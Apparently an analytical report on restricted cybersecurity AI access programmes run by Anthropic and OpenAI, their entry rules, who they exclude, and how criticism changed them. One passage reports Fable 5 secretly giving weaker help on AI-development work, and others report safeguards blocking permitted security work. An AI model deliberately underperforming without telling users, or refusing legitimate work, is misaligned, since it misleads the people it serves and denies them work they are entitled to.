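Anthropic first chose organisations itself, starting Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports the programme's later growth. When explaining the expansion, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards needed for a wider release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Soon afterwards it released Fable 5, whose safeguards were strong but clearly not precise.

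In the autumn Anthropic opened Mythos to people outside Glasswing through the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work covered** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
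| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Main checks** | Identity or business registration, account security | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authority to test such systems; review together with the US government |
| **Users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

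Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything a user describes as malicious at every tier. It also warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work. Anthropic (2026) told one approved user by email that staff would review a specific block if the user reported it as a false positive. Ordinary users don't get this individual review.

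The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. An approved analyst whom Fable blocks can now ask the same model under its other name, so the exclusion matters less than it seems to. When Talos ran its log test in the summer, its approved account did not have this option.

### Who is left out?

The access rules most clearly disadvantage freelance penetration testers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, however skilled they are, and Defense Access doesn't cover offensive work. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access through a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Otherwise it must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. The rules guard against criminals, who can register a company in an afternoon, but they also exclude a good tester who has just started a business.

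Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered money to smaller defenders. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Subsidies help organisations that can't afford the tools, such as some hospitals, but they don't help testers who are excluded by the entry rules.

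Getting access is faster than it was in July, when Hugging Face's investigators were looking for a model. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access might be just fast enough for a team in the middle of an attack. But on most business accounts an administrator must then switch the access on, and customers who use Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. A team that applies in advance avoids most of this delay.

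Foreign defenders have more reason to worry than American ones. When the US government began to relax the June controls, it restored access to Mythos only for US organisations. It also helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a European grid operator that wants this tier has to satisfy both the US government and Anthropic. The companies can reply that they serve foreign defenders too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that about 150 new members came from 15 countries, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes access for NATO and allied cyber agencies. This is less reassuring for defenders in countries without such ties to the United States.

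Good evidence supports the complaint that the schemes favour partners. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names 16 early participants in OpenAI's programme. Seven were banks or asset managers, and most of the others were large technology and security companies. In June, OpenAI's general rules barred members from using trusted access to serve customers. That same month it launched a partner programme that let vetted security companies do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By August, Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and others could build the models into their products, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports, but a small competitor with ordinary approval could not.

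Anthropic defends partnerships in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) by arguing that the riskiest misuse needs direct access to a model. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or an alert can't steer Mythos into writing an exploit. One partner can also pass the benefit on to thousands of small companies that would never apply for access themselves. This is a good argument for small buyers, but partnerships don't help small vendors, whose larger rivals now sell something they can't.

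The partnerships also complicate the vendors' complaint. OpenAI's May announcement included an endorsement from Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, who said the technology's value lay in "the enterprise-ready framework we wrap around it". Three months later, while Cisco was selling this framework for hosted models, its own threat researchers published an essay on the safety penalty in which Bianco advised customers to keep an alternative to those models.

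### Which changes did complaints cause?

Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 are the clearest case. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with some work on developing leading AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Users were notified when the security and biology safeguards took effect, but not when this one did. Goldman reported that researchers objected within hours of the release on 9 June. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the hidden safeguard strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly.

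A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives, but Anthropic now called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and the company warned that users might see more false positives for a while.

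The complaint plainly caused this change, since Anthropic did what the critics asked and admitted they were right. But Anthropic kept the limits, which Willison would have liked it to drop, and gave up some accuracy to be honest about them. Most of the critics were AI researchers and developers rather than security vendors, so the episode shows that public pressure can change what an AI company does, but it doesn't show that vendors' marketing has that effect.

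The causes of the other changes are less clear:

| Change | Documented reason | Role of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter Fable 5 security classifier, July | Amazon's report and work with the government | None evident; the change blocked more harmless requests |
| Looser Fable 5 biology classifier, August | Anthropic had deliberately launched with very broad blocks and kept refining them | Possibly some effect on the timing |
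| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | OpenAI cites researchers who met "persistent refusals" with the earlier model | Direct, by OpenAI's account |
| Verified access to Mythos, autumn | Anthropic had already announced the plan when it expanded Glasswing | Too late for Hugging Face or Bianco to have prompted the plan |
| Fewer security blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce unwanted blocks | Unknown |

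Anthropic would probably have loosened its biology classifier even without user complaints, though perhaps not as soon. Users complained in June and the blocks fell sharply in August, but this timing doesn't prove that the complaints caused the change. Anthropic says it chose the broad classifier so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier, and expected legitimate users to be frustrated.

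OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6-Cyber is better evidence because it mentions the complaint and the remedy together. But OpenAI was explaining its own product launch, and listening to researchers is a more attractive reason to give than wanting more sales. Both reasons may be true, since a company that loosens a model for verified users wins back some of the customers who left because of refusals.

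### When a rival has fewer safeguards

Some companies' safety policies also take competitors into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous ability. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

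Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 similarly said that the company might not adopt some measures unless others in the field did. Anthropic's policy had a comparable exception from 2024, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a serious risk that a rival was already creating. In February 2026 Anthropic went further by separating the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and by dropping an earlier commitment to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind.

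These clauses resemble the handicap argument in treating one-sided restraint as a sacrifice that may achieve little, but their reasoning is closer to the inevitability argument. They depend on how much risk a company would add once someone else has released a similar system. That is a sensible question, and the answer varies by task. For example, GLM-5.3 would be a poor reason to relax limits on building exploits, because it still trailed the best hosted models at that task.

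OpenAI's conditions make its clause stricter than most vendors' versions of the argument, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Safeguards could also get progressively weaker. If every company only has to stay somewhat safer than its least careful rival, that rival can lower the standard for all of them.

When OpenAI announced the new Daybreak tiers, it wrote that trusted defenders should have the best AI "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". It didn't invoke its competitor clause. The vendors' argument therefore appears more openly in AI companies' access schemes than in their competitor clauses. OpenAI has much the same fear as Bianco but concludes that defenders need vetted access rather than the final say.

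### Warnings that also advertise

In a draft that became public by accident in March, Anthropic wrote that Mythos was far ahead of other models in hacking ability and was a sign of coming attacks that would outpace defenders. After Fortune (2026) reported the model's existence, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security companies fell by 5% to 11%. Investors treated the safety warning as news about a competitor, fearing that such models would reduce demand for traditional security products.

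Anthropic now competes more directly. Since August, its Claude Security service has used Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code and suggest repairs, and it charges them for the computing they use. Customers get the model's results, though at the time most of them couldn't use the model directly. This is safer than open access, for the reason Anthropic gives, and it also gives Anthropic a product that rivals without such a model can't match. The $35 million fund pays out in Claude credits, which cost Anthropic less than their face value and may turn recipients into regular users.

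The warnings could still be true. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from most buyers for months, and OpenAI delayed Astra after its tests found critical hacking abilities. These decisions are some evidence that the companies believed their own warnings, although restricting access to a product can also generate good publicity.

In late August, more than 100 organisations, including AI companies and security vendors, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. The number of signatories later passed 150. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and major banks, according to TechInformed. The signatories asked governments to pay for cyber defence and speed up the growth of trusted access, and asked AI companies for "responsible model access", funding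 and training.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* described a stronger request, that defenders get the most capable models during major incidents. The version on OpenAI's site doesn't include this request or ask for early access to new models. Axios also noted that the signatories had made no commitments and set no deadlines. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine thought the signatories should put up their own money before asking taxpayers to fund "another generation of security products", and wanted basic repairs first, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet. OpenAI's $1 billion programme, announced on 3 September, partly meets the first objection, though much of it is access to OpenAI's own products.

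Vendors could use the letter to market their products. In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published on Sophos's website, Peterson explained why the company had signed the letter, then presented its product Sophos Fusion as an example of the letter's principles in practice. Sophos belongs to both OpenAI's partner programme and Project Glasswing, so wider trusted access would give it more to sell.

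Hugging Face also signed the letter, although its chief executive had called in July for every defender to have powerful models "without restrictions". The letter asks governments to expand schemes that keep restrictions in place for anyone who hasn't passed a check.
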